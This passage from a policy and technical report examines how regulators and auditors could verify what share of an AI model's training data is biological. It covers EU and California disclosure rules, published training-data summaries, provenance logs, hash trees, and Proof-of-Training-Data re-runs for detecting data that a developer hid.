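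The entries on private data are the weakest for a rule based on hazard. If a developer licenses a database of measurements that show how mutations affect a virus's ability to spread, the licensing section only requires it to tick a box for the type of data. The developer also has no duty to report whether it removed dangerous sequences, because the section on data processing covers copyright and illegal content and excludes choices about what data to select.

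### What the AI Office can demand

The duty to publish began on August 2, 2025, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could only start enforcing it on August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before the duty began. The AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly and request corrections. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission reserved the right to revise the form before enforcement began, but a summary that OpenAI published in September 2026 has the same fields and size bands as the original form.

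The AI Act also lets the office get information beyond the summary by requesting a developer's technical documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The office can fine developers who supply incorrect or misleading information. If the information is insufficient, it can evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes a standard form for the technical documentation. Developers state the amount of training data, with its unit, and describe the data's origin and main characteristics, such as the domains it covers. A large biological component should appear there, but developers don't have to break the total down by domain. They give the form to the AI Office on request and don't have to publish it, so trade secrets are a weaker reason for leaving things out. Not every developer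 has committed to using the form. Blankvoort and colleagues note that xAI signed only the code's chapter on security and declined the one on transparency.

The AI Office could presumably ask a developer what share of its training data is biological, but it would have to explain why it needs the figure, since no duty in the AI Act depends on it. The request would be easiest to justify for the most powerful models, because their developers must assess severe risks, including help with biological weapons. When it supervises the public summaries, the office does not plan to check whether developers used particular works, so a routine review is unlikely to reveal that a summary omits a file of virus genomes.

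### California's AB 2013

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. The law covers systems released since January 1, 2022. Popular AI (2026) counts 12 topics that developers must address in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* According to the law's text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, these include the datasets' sources or owners, the types of data points, and the number of data points, "which may be in general ranges". A developer that gave a number for each type would reveal each type's rough share of the data, but developers can apparently give a single total instead.

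The law firm ECJ points out that an earlier version of the bill required a "description of each dataset", which legislators replaced with the high-level summary partly because a developer's choice of datasets might itself be a secret. The firm still thinks a single summary covering all datasets is arguably contrary to the law's text and purpose. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* calls it an open question whether describing the data as a large corpus of internet text and images would be enough.

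AB 2013 may cover more biological models than the European rule. Its definition of generative AI includes systems that produce synthetic content resembling their training data, which arguably include protein generators. Goodwin (2026), another law firm, warns that AB 2013 may also cover companies that materially modify somebody else's model.

The penalties, however, are weak. The law names no enforcement agency and sets no fine, so the state would probably have to sue under its Unfair Competition Law, which allows at most $2,500 per violation (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*). At $2 per chip-hour, the 768 chips that trained xTrimoPGLM-100B would cost that much in under two hours. Unless a court counted a great many violations, a developer could treat the penalty as a minor expense. Private plaintiffs can also sue, but they must show that the missing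 disclosure itself cost them money, and they can't collect civil penalties.

AB 2013 also has no exemption for trade secrets, which led to a lawsuit before the law took effect. xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued in December 2025 and called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In January 2026, xAI asked for an injunction, arguing that the law is too vague and takes the company's data without compensation, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). xAI also argues that the state is forcing it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment.

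Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on March 4, 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026), he found that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to prove the law unconstitutional. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which governments may regulate more freely than other speech. xAI wants the appeals court to apply a stricter test, which would require California to have a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. The appeals court heard the case on November 18 and, according to Popular AI, had published no decision by November 28. The law remains in force during the appeal.

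California's lawyers defend the law partly by arguing that developers need only give high-level descriptions, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. A state that required developers to publish exact shares would find that argument harder to make. Lawfare expects the appeal to influence how courts treat other AI transparency laws. A regulator could avoid much of the trade-secret problem by collecting the figure in confidence, because rivals would not see it.

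### What developers have published

In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries under the EU rule and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Four smaller developers had published one: Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and Bria AI. They also assessed a document that Microsoft had posted with its Phi-4 model, because it was structured like the official form.

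They scored the five documents against 242 criteria for transparency and usefulness. The Swiss summary did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, and Microsoft's did worst, with 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered a question on the form about its training data by writing that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

These scores measure how well a developer filled in the form. The researchers could not compare the answers with the training data, so a well-written false summary could have earned an A. Bria AI, which reported using only licensed data, got full marks for transparency in every section on data sources because the Commission requires so little information about licensed data. A developer that had licensed a collection of virus genomes could get full marks in those sections without mentioning viruses.

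OpenAI published its first summaries just before enforcement began. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated July 29, and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated July 30. The timing suggests that the prospect of fines influenced OpenAI's decision to publish.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) followed in September and shows what a leading developer now discloses. OpenAI ticked the highest size band for text, images, audio and video, and wrote "N/A" under "other". It named one large public dataset, Common Crawl, and described its private datasets as covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts". The Commission asks for a list of the top domain names, but OpenAI gave types of website, such as patent repositories and government resources. It also said the disclosures apply to later releases of the model. If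 OpenAI fine-tuned a later release on biology, the summary would not show this until OpenAI published an update, which the Commission requires within six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

The "N/A" could mean that there are no DNA or protein sequences outside ordinary documents, or that OpenAI counts sequences as text. The list of public datasets is more useful. If it is complete, no public dataset other than Common Crawl exceeded 3% of the public text. It would then take at least 17 sequence archives counted as text to make up half of the public text, which is implausible because there are few large archives and they overlap a lot. So if OpenAI filled in the form correctly, biological sequences almost certainly don't make up most of the public text. The summary doesn't support the same conclusion about private data.

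The California filings contain much less. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a short statement covering all the company's systems, and it gives the size of the training data only as "trillions of tokens". Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) goes through the law's topics in order but describes the sources only as publicly accessible, licensed and proprietary datasets. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that the early filings from OpenAI and Anthropic fell well short of detailing particular datasets. xAI, which is challenging the law, has also posted a summary, and Popular AI found that it names only broad groups of sources. The developer of the mostly biological model in the worked example could truthfully describe its sources in the same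 words.

### Whether coarse statements are worth having

Shen and colleagues argue that policies of this kind rest on three fallacies. One is the assumption that the information a law requires will serve the law's purpose. For instance, people who want to know whether a developer trained on their personal data need a way to look it up in the dataset, and no current policy gives them one. There is a similar gap for biological data. A majority test needs the share of training data that is biological, and neither the EU nor California requires developers to disclose it. Lawmakers could fix this quite easily by adding a line to the disclosure form.

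Shen and colleagues use American food labels to show why enforcement is a harder problem. When the Food and Drug Administration tested a random sample of products in 1994, 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped checking labels by random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Food labels should be easier to check than AI data summaries, because a laboratory can measure the vitamins in a packet, whereas the figures in a summary are too general for anyone to verify from the model alone. Researchers have some methods for testing whether a known piece of data went into training, but to find undisclosed data they first have to guess what to look for.

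Requiring disclosure does not necessarily change how companies behave, because they can over-report instead. After sesame became a labelled allergen in the United States, more products listed it as an ingredient, since listing it carried less risk than leaving it out. In its California statement, OpenAI similarly warns that its data "may be protected by copyright" and "may include personal information", which is true whatever the data contains. If a law required developers to disclose biological data in general terms, many would probably write that their data may include some.

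The usual reply is that even a coarse statement creates liability and gives other people something to test. An employee or data supplier who knows that a published statement is false has something specific to report, and Shen and colleagues accept that investigations may have to start from such complaints. Competitors can sometimes sue too, though they may not win. In 2014 the US Supreme Court allowed the juice company POM Wonderful to sue Coca-Cola over claims about pomegranate juice, but a jury found for Coca-Cola two years later. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting California's law, also argues that mandatory disclosure can weaken large companies' control over information about their own systems.

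This reply is convincing for statements that could turn out to be false. OpenAI's list of public datasets is one, because evidence of a second dataset above 3% would contradict it. "Trillions of tokens" is so vague that almost no evidence could contradict it. Shen and colleagues advise governments not to require disclosures that are impossible to verify, unless they also build the means to check them. That seems too strict for a composition share. Outsiders may be unable to check the figure when the developer files it, but a court can order an inspection years later, as happened with OpenAI's data. A developer that expects this has a reason to report the share correctly, if it must keep the data.

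### Bought, inherited and mislabelled data

A developer can also sign a false statement in good faith. If it buys a collection described as scientific text, it may not know how many sequences the collection contains, and will repeat the seller's description in its attestation. The EU form does little to correct this, since it allows a general description for private datasets that are not publicly known. A regulator could hold the developer responsible for all its training data, whoever supplied it. Developers would then presumably demand guarantees from their suppliers or sort the data themselves.

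Data inherited from another model is harder to trace. A company that modifies an existing model and has to publish an EU summary names the original model but describes only the data it added. Readers must combine this with the original developer's summary, which may not exist. Blankvoort and colleagues ran into this problem with SpeakLeash's Bielik, a fine-tuned Mistral model, because Mistral had published no summary at the time. Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B also came from an earlier model, and its summary did not describe that model's data.

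Many companies that fine-tune a model don't have to publish a training data summary. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company generally counts as the provider of a modified model only if the modification took more than a third of the computing used for the original. In the earlier example of pretraining on text followed by fine-tuning on DNA, the second stage takes about 7% as much computing as the first, so a separate company doing the fine-tuning would normally not have to publish a summary. The original developer's summary could be accurate without mentioning DNA.

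Labelling errors matter most near a threshold. Suppose a developer's software misses one in twenty biological tokens but never labels other tokens as biological. If the developer reports a share of 48%, the true share is 48 / 0.95, or about 50.5%, so most of the training data is biological. If developers had to report their error rate along with the share, regulators could see which cases are too close to the threshold to decide, and could more easily distinguish an honest mistake from a lie.

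### What an outside auditor signs

A regulator can also require an independent auditor to sign off the developer's statement. How much assurance this adds depends on what the auditor examined. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* in June 2026, which gives a good idea of current practice. Under these guidelines, auditors collect existing reports such as SOC 2 (an accountant's examination of a company's controls) and certificates under ISO 42001 (a standard for managing AI). They confirm that the earlier audits covered the systems used for training and data preparation, and they review dataset licences and contracts with outside data suppliers.

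One procedure comes closer to testing completeness. The auditor obtains a list of all the models the company developed or changed during the period and compares it with training job logs and other records. A training job with no matching model on the list would suggest the list is incomplete. The auditor then picks a sample of models and checks whether the required documents and tests exist for each.

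An auditor can complete all this without opening a training file. The work establishes that the company has rules for handling data and follows them, which makes careless errors less likely. But if the company states that 33% of its tokens are biological, that figure is unverified unless the auditor checks it against the data. An auditor with access to the data could do this inexpensively by drawing 2,400 random tokens, as described earlier, and then sign a statement that gives the estimated share, the unit and the margin of error. A regulator would have to specify this procedure to make it routine, because an auditor whom the developer pays has little reason to insist on it.

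Financial auditors find missing items by tracing payments, and this also works for purchased data. If a developer's accounts show a payment to a company that sells sequence data and the attestation doesn't mention that company, the auditor has a reason to investigate. But the large public sequence archives are free to download, so there is no invoice. To find out whether a developer used one, an auditor needs provenance logs, which record where data came from and when it entered training, or stronger technical evidence, such as reports signed by the chips that ran the training.

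## Records kept during data preparation and training

A developer's computers can record each step between the download of a file and the finished model. This provenance log can also show how many times the model was trained on each file.

### From a public archive to a training batch

When the developer in the worked example downloads a file containing a bacterial genome of 5 million letters, the log should record the source, the date, the archive's release number, and the file's size and category. A large DNA dataset needs many such entries. *OpenGenome*, the dataset behind the DNA model Evo 1.5, combines about 80,000 genomes of bacteria and archaea with more than two million sequences from viruses and plasmids (small, separate pieces of DNA), according to *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model*. It totals about 300 billion letters, the same as the distinct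 DNA in the worked example.

The developer then cleans the file and removes duplicates. For NTv2, another DNA model, cleaning meant replacing every letter other than A, C, G and T with N, according to *COMET* (2024). The developers of RNA-FM, an RNA model, removed identical sequences and had 23.7 million left. For both steps, the developer should record in the log the program used, its settings, and the amount of data before and after.

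Next, a program cuts the genome into pieces and converts them to tokens. NTv2's pieces were 6,100 letters long and shared 50 letters with each neighbour, so the pieces contained about 0.8% more letters than the genomes. The log should also name the tokenizer, which affects the token count much more than the overlap does. GENERator, listed in *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences* (2025), uses one token for every six letters, so its 386 billion letters would make about 64 billion tokens. At one letter per token and 2,048 tokens per piece, the bacterial genome is cut into about 2,440 pieces.

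The last entries concern training itself. Mixing weights determine how often the training program draws from each source. The order lists the pieces in every batch, which is the group of pieces the model processes between updates to its weights. The model in the worked example processes its DNA data three times, so each of the 2,440 pieces should appear in the list three times.

An auditor could calculate a biological share after each step. In the table, the amounts for the first two steps are invented, and the rest come from the worked example.

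| Step | What the log should record | DNA | Text | Biological share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download | Source, date, release, size, category | 400 billion letters | 10,000 billion characters | 4% |
| Filtering | Program, settings, amounts removed | 380 billion letters | 4,000 billion characters | 9% |
| Deduplication | Similarity threshold, records removed | 300 billion letters | 2,400 billion characters | 11% |
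| Conversion to tokens | Cutting rule, tokenizer | 300 billion tokens | 600 billion tokens | 33% |
| Mixing and training | Actual weights, pieces in each batch | 900 billion tokens | 600 billion tokens | 60% |

Only the last row gives the share of tokens read in training. To calculate it, the auditor divides the number of biological tokens in all the batches by the total number of tokens in them, which requires a category for every token. Developers often make this difficult by packing several documents into one piece. For Pythia, a family of open language models, the research group EleutherAI packed documents together without marking where each one ended, according to *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024). A piece might then be half gene sequence and half web page. The auditor therefore can't use the category labels in this calculation unless the log maps positions in the token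 stream back to the original files.

### Checking one file out of four

A developer that keeps its own log can also edit it, but cryptographic hashes make later edits detectable. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 32 bytes. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. A developer can publish a file's hash to commit to its contents without revealing them.

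A hash tree does the same for many files at once. Here is a dataset with four:

| File | Content | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bacterial genome | 4 million |
| 2 | Plasmids | 2 million |
| 3 | Web pages | 3 million |
| 4 | Scientific papers | 1 million |

The developer hashes each file to get h1, h2, h3 and h4. It then joins the hashes in pairs and applies the hash function H again:

h12 = H(h1 | h2)

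h34 = H(h3 | h4)

root = H(h12 | h34)

Finally, the developer signs the root with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

To check file 3, an auditor needs the file, h4, h12 and the signed root. The auditor hashes the file to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34, and compares the result with the root. If they match, file 3 was in the tree when the developer signed the root, and nobody has changed the file since. The other three files stay with the developer. Doubling the number of files adds only one hash to the check, so checking a file in a dataset of a billion takes 30 hashes, which total less than a kilobyte.

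The auditor can also use the tree to estimate the composition share if the developer hashes the token counts along with the files and includes at each junction the total for everything below it. The root then covers 10 million tokens, with 6 million on the left side and 4 million on the right. An auditor who draws token number 7,000,000 at random knows that it is on the right, in file 3. The developer has to produce that file, and the auditor can confirm that it contains web pages and that the totals add up. After 2,400 draws, the auditor has the same two-point margin of error as someone sampling with access to the whole dataset. The developer signed the root before the draws, so it can't rearrange the files to suit them. If data is repeated during training, the counts should include every pass.

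None of this shows that the log was accurate when the developer signed it. A developer could label a virus genome as web text, or build a tree from files it never used, and the log would still pass every check. A developer that signs after training may also have made up the log just before signing. A regulator could require developers to deposit a root before training starts and another every few days, so that they would have to plan any deception in advance.

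Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, a proposal from Germany's federal cybersecurity office, lists what a signed log must contain so that someone can verify it later. The list includes hashes of the data, the order in which the data was used, the network's design, its initial weights and the training procedure. An auditor who has the log and the data can repeat the training and compare the results. As Berghoff points out, even a perfect match would only confirm which data the developer used, so someone would still have to inspect the data itself.

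### Models with public records

A few developers publish nearly everything such a log would contain. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) describe 16 models, each with 154 checkpoints, and a tool that rebuilds the exact contents of every training batch. They trained half of the models on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and half on a version without near-duplicates. Every model was trained on about 300 billion tokens, but the Pile contains 334 billion and the deduplicated version 207 billion. The models trained on the Pile therefore missed about a tenth of it, while the others went through the deduplicated version about one and a half times. Biderman and colleagues therefore urge researchers to count from the rebuilt batches.

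The Allen Institute for AI publishes similar records for its OLMo models. With *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), it released a pool of 9 trillion tokens of source text and, separately, the mix of about 6 trillion tokens prepared for pretraining. The paper notes that a mix may repeat data from the pool. An auditor who measured only the pool could therefore get the wrong share. The release also includes the training code, logs and checkpoints.

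Even good records can be hard to use. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) thanks two people for help in reconstructing OLMo's training data, and both names are on the Olmo 3 author list. A regulator would probably need similar help from a developer's staff.

Public records can also be wrong. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* excludes the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model because its checkpoints might not match the recorded data order. EleutherAI (2023) lists the deduplicated Pile as the training data for one version of this model, pythia-2.8b-deduped. But an undated attempt to reproduce the start of its training, *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, suggests that EleutherAI used the standard Pile. The author calls this evidence "convincing but not conclusive". The author also found corrupt files among the published checkpoints,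 including a series in which every checkpoint was a copy of the same finished model.

A mix-up like this could considerably change a category's reported share of the training data. Deduplication removed 38% of the Pile's tokens, so a category with no duplicates that made up 10% of the standard Pile would make up 16% of the deduplicated one. EleutherAI had no apparent reason to mislead anybody and had made its records unusually easy to check. A signed hash tree would not have prevented the error, because the developer would have signed the wrong dataset name.

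Most developers publish far less. *What Carries Forward* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) examined the pretraining documentation of 41 models or groups of models from 17 families. The documentation gave the size of the training data for 37 of them, but described its composition by domain well enough to meet the criterion for only three. All three were among the 14 whose developers also released the data or enough information to replicate it. Others could work out the composition of the remaining 11 in that group, but the developers had not published an adequate breakdown themselves. The developers of the other 27 released little beyond the weights.

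Documentation does not reliably improve over time. In 24 comparisons between successive releases, Islam and Zaman counted 28 cases in which a developer began to meet a criterion and 38 in which it stopped. Meta, for example, named the data sources for the first Llama model and gave their sampling proportions, but later Llama reports contain no equivalent breakdown. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of Hugging Face downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) finds that developers are least open about data. These findings cover only what developers publish, and a developer may keep detailed logs that it could show to a regulator in confidence.

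### Tools for keeping the log

The software industry already has tools that record how a program was made, and AI developers could adapt them to training. One of them, in-toto, collects signed statements about each step in making a program, so that users can check that the right people performed the right steps in the right order. SLSA sets rules for building software and defines a format for recording how it was built. Model Signing, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, lets users verify that they have the model file the developer released, but it doesn't record the training data.

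*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) combines several of these ideas in a system for the whole life of a model. The software hashes every input and output of a step, such as filtering or training, and signs a record of what happened. Each record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so an auditor can trace a model back to its original datasets. The records go into a hash tree that accepts additions but no changes. Atlas signs the records with keys held in secure hardware, which makes the signatures harder for a developer's staff to forge.

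The extra work increased training time by less than 8% in preliminary tests at Intel Labs. Those tests involved fine-tuning small models, so they provide little evidence of how much it would slow pretraining on a thousand chips, and the paper leaves better support for training across many machines to future work. Atlas also doesn't calculate what share of the training data falls in each category. Its records would show that a particular dataset went into a training run, but the developer would have to add token counts for each category to those records.

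In *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026), RAND, a US research institute, proposes a log of this kind for biology. Design programs would produce signed records of how a user arrived at a DNA sequence, and a DNA manufacturer could then check whether an order came from a legitimate project. The proposal covers a model's designs, not its training data, so it wouldn't help establish what share of that data falls in a regulated category.

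It is still relevant because it uses the same components, which Berke and colleagues consider mature. They see greater obstacles in the lack of an institution to run the shared system, the uneven burden on researchers, and the shortage of people to review the records. They advise policymakers to work out the governance before investing further in the technology. Their advice seems right for training logs too, since no regulator is currently responsible for reading them.

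### How accurate the entries are

The largest relevant audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), examined the licences of 1,858 fine-tuning datasets in 44 popular collections, tracing each dataset back to its creators. More than 70% of the licences on the hosting sites GitHub and Hugging Face were unspecified. Of the Hugging Face licences analysed, 66% were in a different use category from the one the dataset's author had chosen, often a more permissive one. The original information gets lost or altered as people copy, combine and re-upload datasets.

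Licences are easier to mislabel than categories because the data itself doesn't show which licence applies. A file of DNA letters is recognisable as DNA even if its label is wrong, so the error rate for "biological sequence" is probably much lower than the 66% for licences. Labels that depend on outside knowledge, such as which virus a fragment comes from or whether a laboratory measured a property or a program predicted it, could be about as unreliable as licences. A rule based on hazard levels would depend on such labels.

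More recent evidence suggests that basic metadata is still often missing. Longpre and colleagues found a recorded size for only 23.6% of the Hugging Face models they studied, and had to estimate the size of the others from their files. They also hired people to fill in details such as data sources for the most downloaded models. Hashing does not correct a bad label, but it can help an auditor who finds one. If the developer has kept the files, the auditor can relabel them and recalculate the share from the same list of batches.

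### Where the log and the training run differ

A log is also incomplete if the developer adds data without passing it through the logging software. An engineer could copy a file directly to the training machines, and the log would remain internally consistent. Comparing the logged tokens with the computing power used would expose a large addition, but not one as small as a single measles genome, which would add only about one part in 100 million to the token count in the worked example.

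Records that the developer doesn't control would help more. Bloomfield and colleagues propose signed logs of who accessed sensitive pathogen data, which an auditor could compare with the developer's own log. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposes a public trust that would supply training data to commercial developers and verify that they used nothing else. Both ideas are more promising for new, restricted data than for the public sequence archives, because anyone could already have a copy of those.

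Mixing weights can cause a subtler error if the log records the planned weights instead of the ones used. *Olmix* (2026), a study of how developers choose these weights, follows a dataset that starts with 24 domains and changes five times as developers add, revise, remove and split sources. Weights from an early version would not describe the final mix. A developer might also plan to draw 60% of its training tokens from DNA data but lower the share to 40% halfway through training. The true share would be 50%, but the original settings file would still list 60%.

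When a training run crashes, the developer restarts from the last checkpoint, and the batches processed between that checkpoint and the crash no longer affect the model. The log should mark them as discarded, or the auditor will count them twice. For part of Olmo 3's training, the developers trained two copies of the model in parallel on 100 billion tokens each and then merged them. A complete log needs to cover both copies, and a regulator would have to decide how to count data that only one of them was trained on.

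Logs often begin too late when a developer builds on an existing model. Evo 1.5 started from Evo 1, which had already been trained on 315 billion tokens, and continued to 470 billion. A log of the second stage alone would cover only a third of the total. Both stages used the same DNA dataset, so the DNA share is 100% with or without the earlier log. But if someone fine-tuned a text model on DNA, a log of the fine-tuning alone would omit the earlier text and make the DNA share appear to be 100%. Islam and Zaman accepted earlier documentation only where the later release explicitly said that it still applied. A regulator could adopt the same rule and treat the share as unknown if the developer can't produce the base model's log.

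The log takes little storage. In the worked example, the order of 730 million pieces would fit in about 6 gigabytes and hashes of all the records in about 20 gigabytes, compared with 2.7 terabytes for the data. Staff time is likely to cost more, because someone has to connect the logging software to every tool that handles data. Bloomfield and colleagues note that organisations often resist this as administrative overhead. If Atlas's 8% overhead held for large runs, logging would add about $220,000 to the $2.75 million that Ettinger and colleagues estimate for training their main 32-billion-parameter model.

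Checkpoints take the most space. One copy of a 15-billion-parameter model is about 30 gigabytes, so saving 154 copies, as Biderman and colleagues did for each Pythia model, would take 4.6 terabytes. Including the other numbers needed to resume training would take several times more. A developer that only wants to count tokens could delete most of the checkpoints, but an auditor needs them to repeat a short stretch of training and check whether the logged data produces the next checkpoint.

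## Re-running parts of the training

Training is a long calculation that someone else can repeat. An auditor who loads one of the developer's checkpoints and trains it on the next batches in the log, with the same settings, should get almost the same weights as the developer's next checkpoint. If the log omits DNA that the developer used, or lists text that the developer didn't use, the auditor's weights should come out different. A re-run can therefore show that a particular dataset produced a particular model, which inspecting the files cannot.

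To let an auditor re-run parts of the training, the developer has to hand over a training transcript, which contains the data in order, the code, the settings and the checkpoints. Suppose the developer in the worked example saved 100 checkpoints at equal intervals. These checkpoints divide the training into 100 segments of 15 billion tokens each, and the auditor can re-run any segment without running the others. If the model went through the DNA three times, the transcript must list each stretch of DNA three times to reproduce the checkpoints.

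### Proof-of-Learning

In 2020, Berghoff proposed re-running the training between selected checkpoints, as part of a defence against attackers who plant manipulated records in the data. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) designed a similar check to let the owner of a stolen model prove that they had trained it. The owner keeps a transcript of the training, with hashes of the records.

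The auditor first checks the starting weights, which must either look like random draws from a distribution that the developer names or come with their own proof. Without this check, a developer could present a model already trained on DNA as untrained and leave the earlier data out of the count. The statistical test that Jia and colleagues used detected prior training after an average of seven steps in one image model and a single step in another. An auditor who knows the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, can check the weights exactly. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an attempt to rebuild the pretraining of DataDecide, a set of openly released models. For each released run of one data recipe at two model sizes, one seed reproduced the starting weights exactly, while the other seeds tried matched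 only some weights that always start at one.

Next, the auditor re-runs the stretches of training where the weights changed most. Jia and colleagues chose these because honest training usually changes the weights in small steps, while faked checkpoints tend to leave large jumps.

The checks covered stretches of training instead of the whole run because chips round their results slightly differently each time, and these differences grow as training continues. On a scale where 1 is the distance between two independently trained models, repeating a single step of the smaller image model's training gave an error of about 0.001, while repeating the entire run gave about 0.95. Restarting from a checkpoint resets the error, and saving one about once per pass through the data kept it well below 1.

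### Proof-of-Training-Data

Proof-of-Learning only has to stop people who want to fake a training run for less than it costs to do one. A developer that wants to hide some of its data has already paid for the training and may be willing to pay more. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, therefore set a stricter standard, which they call Proof-of-Training-Data. It has two conditions:

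Pr(auditor accepts the true dataset) ≥ 1 − δ₁

Pr(auditor rejects any other dataset) ≥ 1 − δ₂

Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be well below one half. The second condition must hold against every false transcript that a developer could feasibly compute, whatever it spends. Choi and colleagues offer tests that make a false transcript hard to construct, but they do not claim to meet this standard.

One is the re-run itself. Call the checkpoint at the start of a segment S, the developer's next checkpoint R, and the auditor's own result A. The reproduction error is

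error = |A − R| / ½(|A − S| + |R − S|)

where the bars mean the distance between two sets of weights. If training moved the weights by 10 units and the auditor ends up 0.1 units from the developer's checkpoint, the error is about 1%. The auditor accepts the segment if the error is below a tolerance chosen to allow for rounding.

Re-running is expensive, so Choi and colleagues added a cheaper test that needs no training. It uses the model's loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a record. The memorisation score of a record at a given checkpoint is

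score = average loss on held-out records − loss on this record

A model usually predicts a record a little better just after training on it. Between the checkpoint before the record's segment and the one after it, the loss on that record should therefore fall more than the loss on held-out records, which are similar data that the developer kept out of training. For example, if the loss on a claimed record falls from 3.0 to 2.9 while the loss on held-out records stays at 3.0, the difference is 0.1. If the developer listed a record but never trained on it, its loss should fall no more than the loss on held-out records.

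The same scores give a rough upper limit on how much of a segment the developer skipped. The auditor sets a threshold at the jump that 10% of held-out records fall below. Skipped records should behave like held-out ones, so if the developer skipped half the claimed records, at least 5% of all the claimed records should fall below the threshold. To get the limit, the auditor divides the percentage of claimed records below the threshold by 10%. If only 0.5% fall below it, the developer can have skipped at most about 5%.

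Choi and colleagues also wanted to stop a developer from looking for a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints. They require it to derive its random seed from the data:

seed = H(H(d₁) | H(d₂) | … | H(dₐ) | r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the records, and r is a number that the developer picks so that it can run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines the starting weights, the order of the records and the choice of held-out records. If the developer later changes one letter of one genome, the seed changes, and so does the whole order. The altered dataset then no longer matches the checkpoints, and the auditor can detect the mismatch by checking where the jumps in memorisation occur. The developer also can't design a record to push the weights in a chosen direction, because it doesn't know what the weights will be when training reaches that record.

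### The 2023 experiments

The models were small even for 2023. Choi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the training into 18 segments of roughly 490 million tokens each. They also used three published Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, because EleutherAI had released the order of their training data.

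Memorisation scores for each segment peaked at the checkpoint immediately after it, as expected. The effect was visible in samples of 1% of the data, and sometimes 0.1%. It was clearer in the larger Pythia models. In the smallest, it faded towards the end of training, but in the largest it was still clear at the last few checkpoints. The effect also persisted when GPT-2 went through its data twice, so it may persist for DNA that a model reads three times. However, all these models learned from ordinary text and code. A DNA model might memorise less, because much of a genome is hard to predict even after a model has seen it.

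The new tests add about 1.3% to the computing used for training. The auditor calculates the loss on four samples, each 1% of the training data, and calculating a loss takes about a third as much computing as training on the same token, so the total is 4 × 1% / 3. Any re-runs add to this total.

The researchers then falsified some of their own transcripts by training GPT-2 on undisclosed data in one of the 18 segments. They added either 50% more text from the same source or 5% more data, consisting of computer code from GitHub. The memorisation test, on a 1% sample, showed no difference from an accurately reported run. But the weights had moved unusually far in the altered segment, and re-running it exposed both additions. The 5% addition was about 25 million tokens, or 0.3% of the whole run. Re-running also exposed an addition of about 3% in the training of the smallest Pythia model.

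In other runs, the model was trained without 5%, 50% or 95% of the data that the transcript listed for a segment. The memorisation test consistently separated honest GPT-2 segments from segments with even a small part of the data missing. It gave a similarly close ceiling for honest segments of the two larger Pythia models but was unreliable for the smallest. A high ceiling doesn't prove that the developer skipped anything, so the auditor would use it to choose which segments to re-run.

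### Hidden DNA and unused text

The difference between these two results matters a lot for a rule about composition. Suppose the developer in the worked example wants to report a biological share just under one half, instead of the true 60%. It can either list slightly more than 300 billion tokens of text the model was never trained on, or leave out slightly more than 300 billion tokens of DNA it was trained on.

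The memorisation test should catch the unused text, which would make up a sixth of the listed data, well above the 5% that the test picked up in GPT-2. But the test can't find the missing DNA, because the auditor can only calculate scores for records it holds, and the developer has kept the DNA records back. The model did train on all the records in the transcript, so their scores look normal. Only re-training can reveal the DNA, through its effect on the weights.

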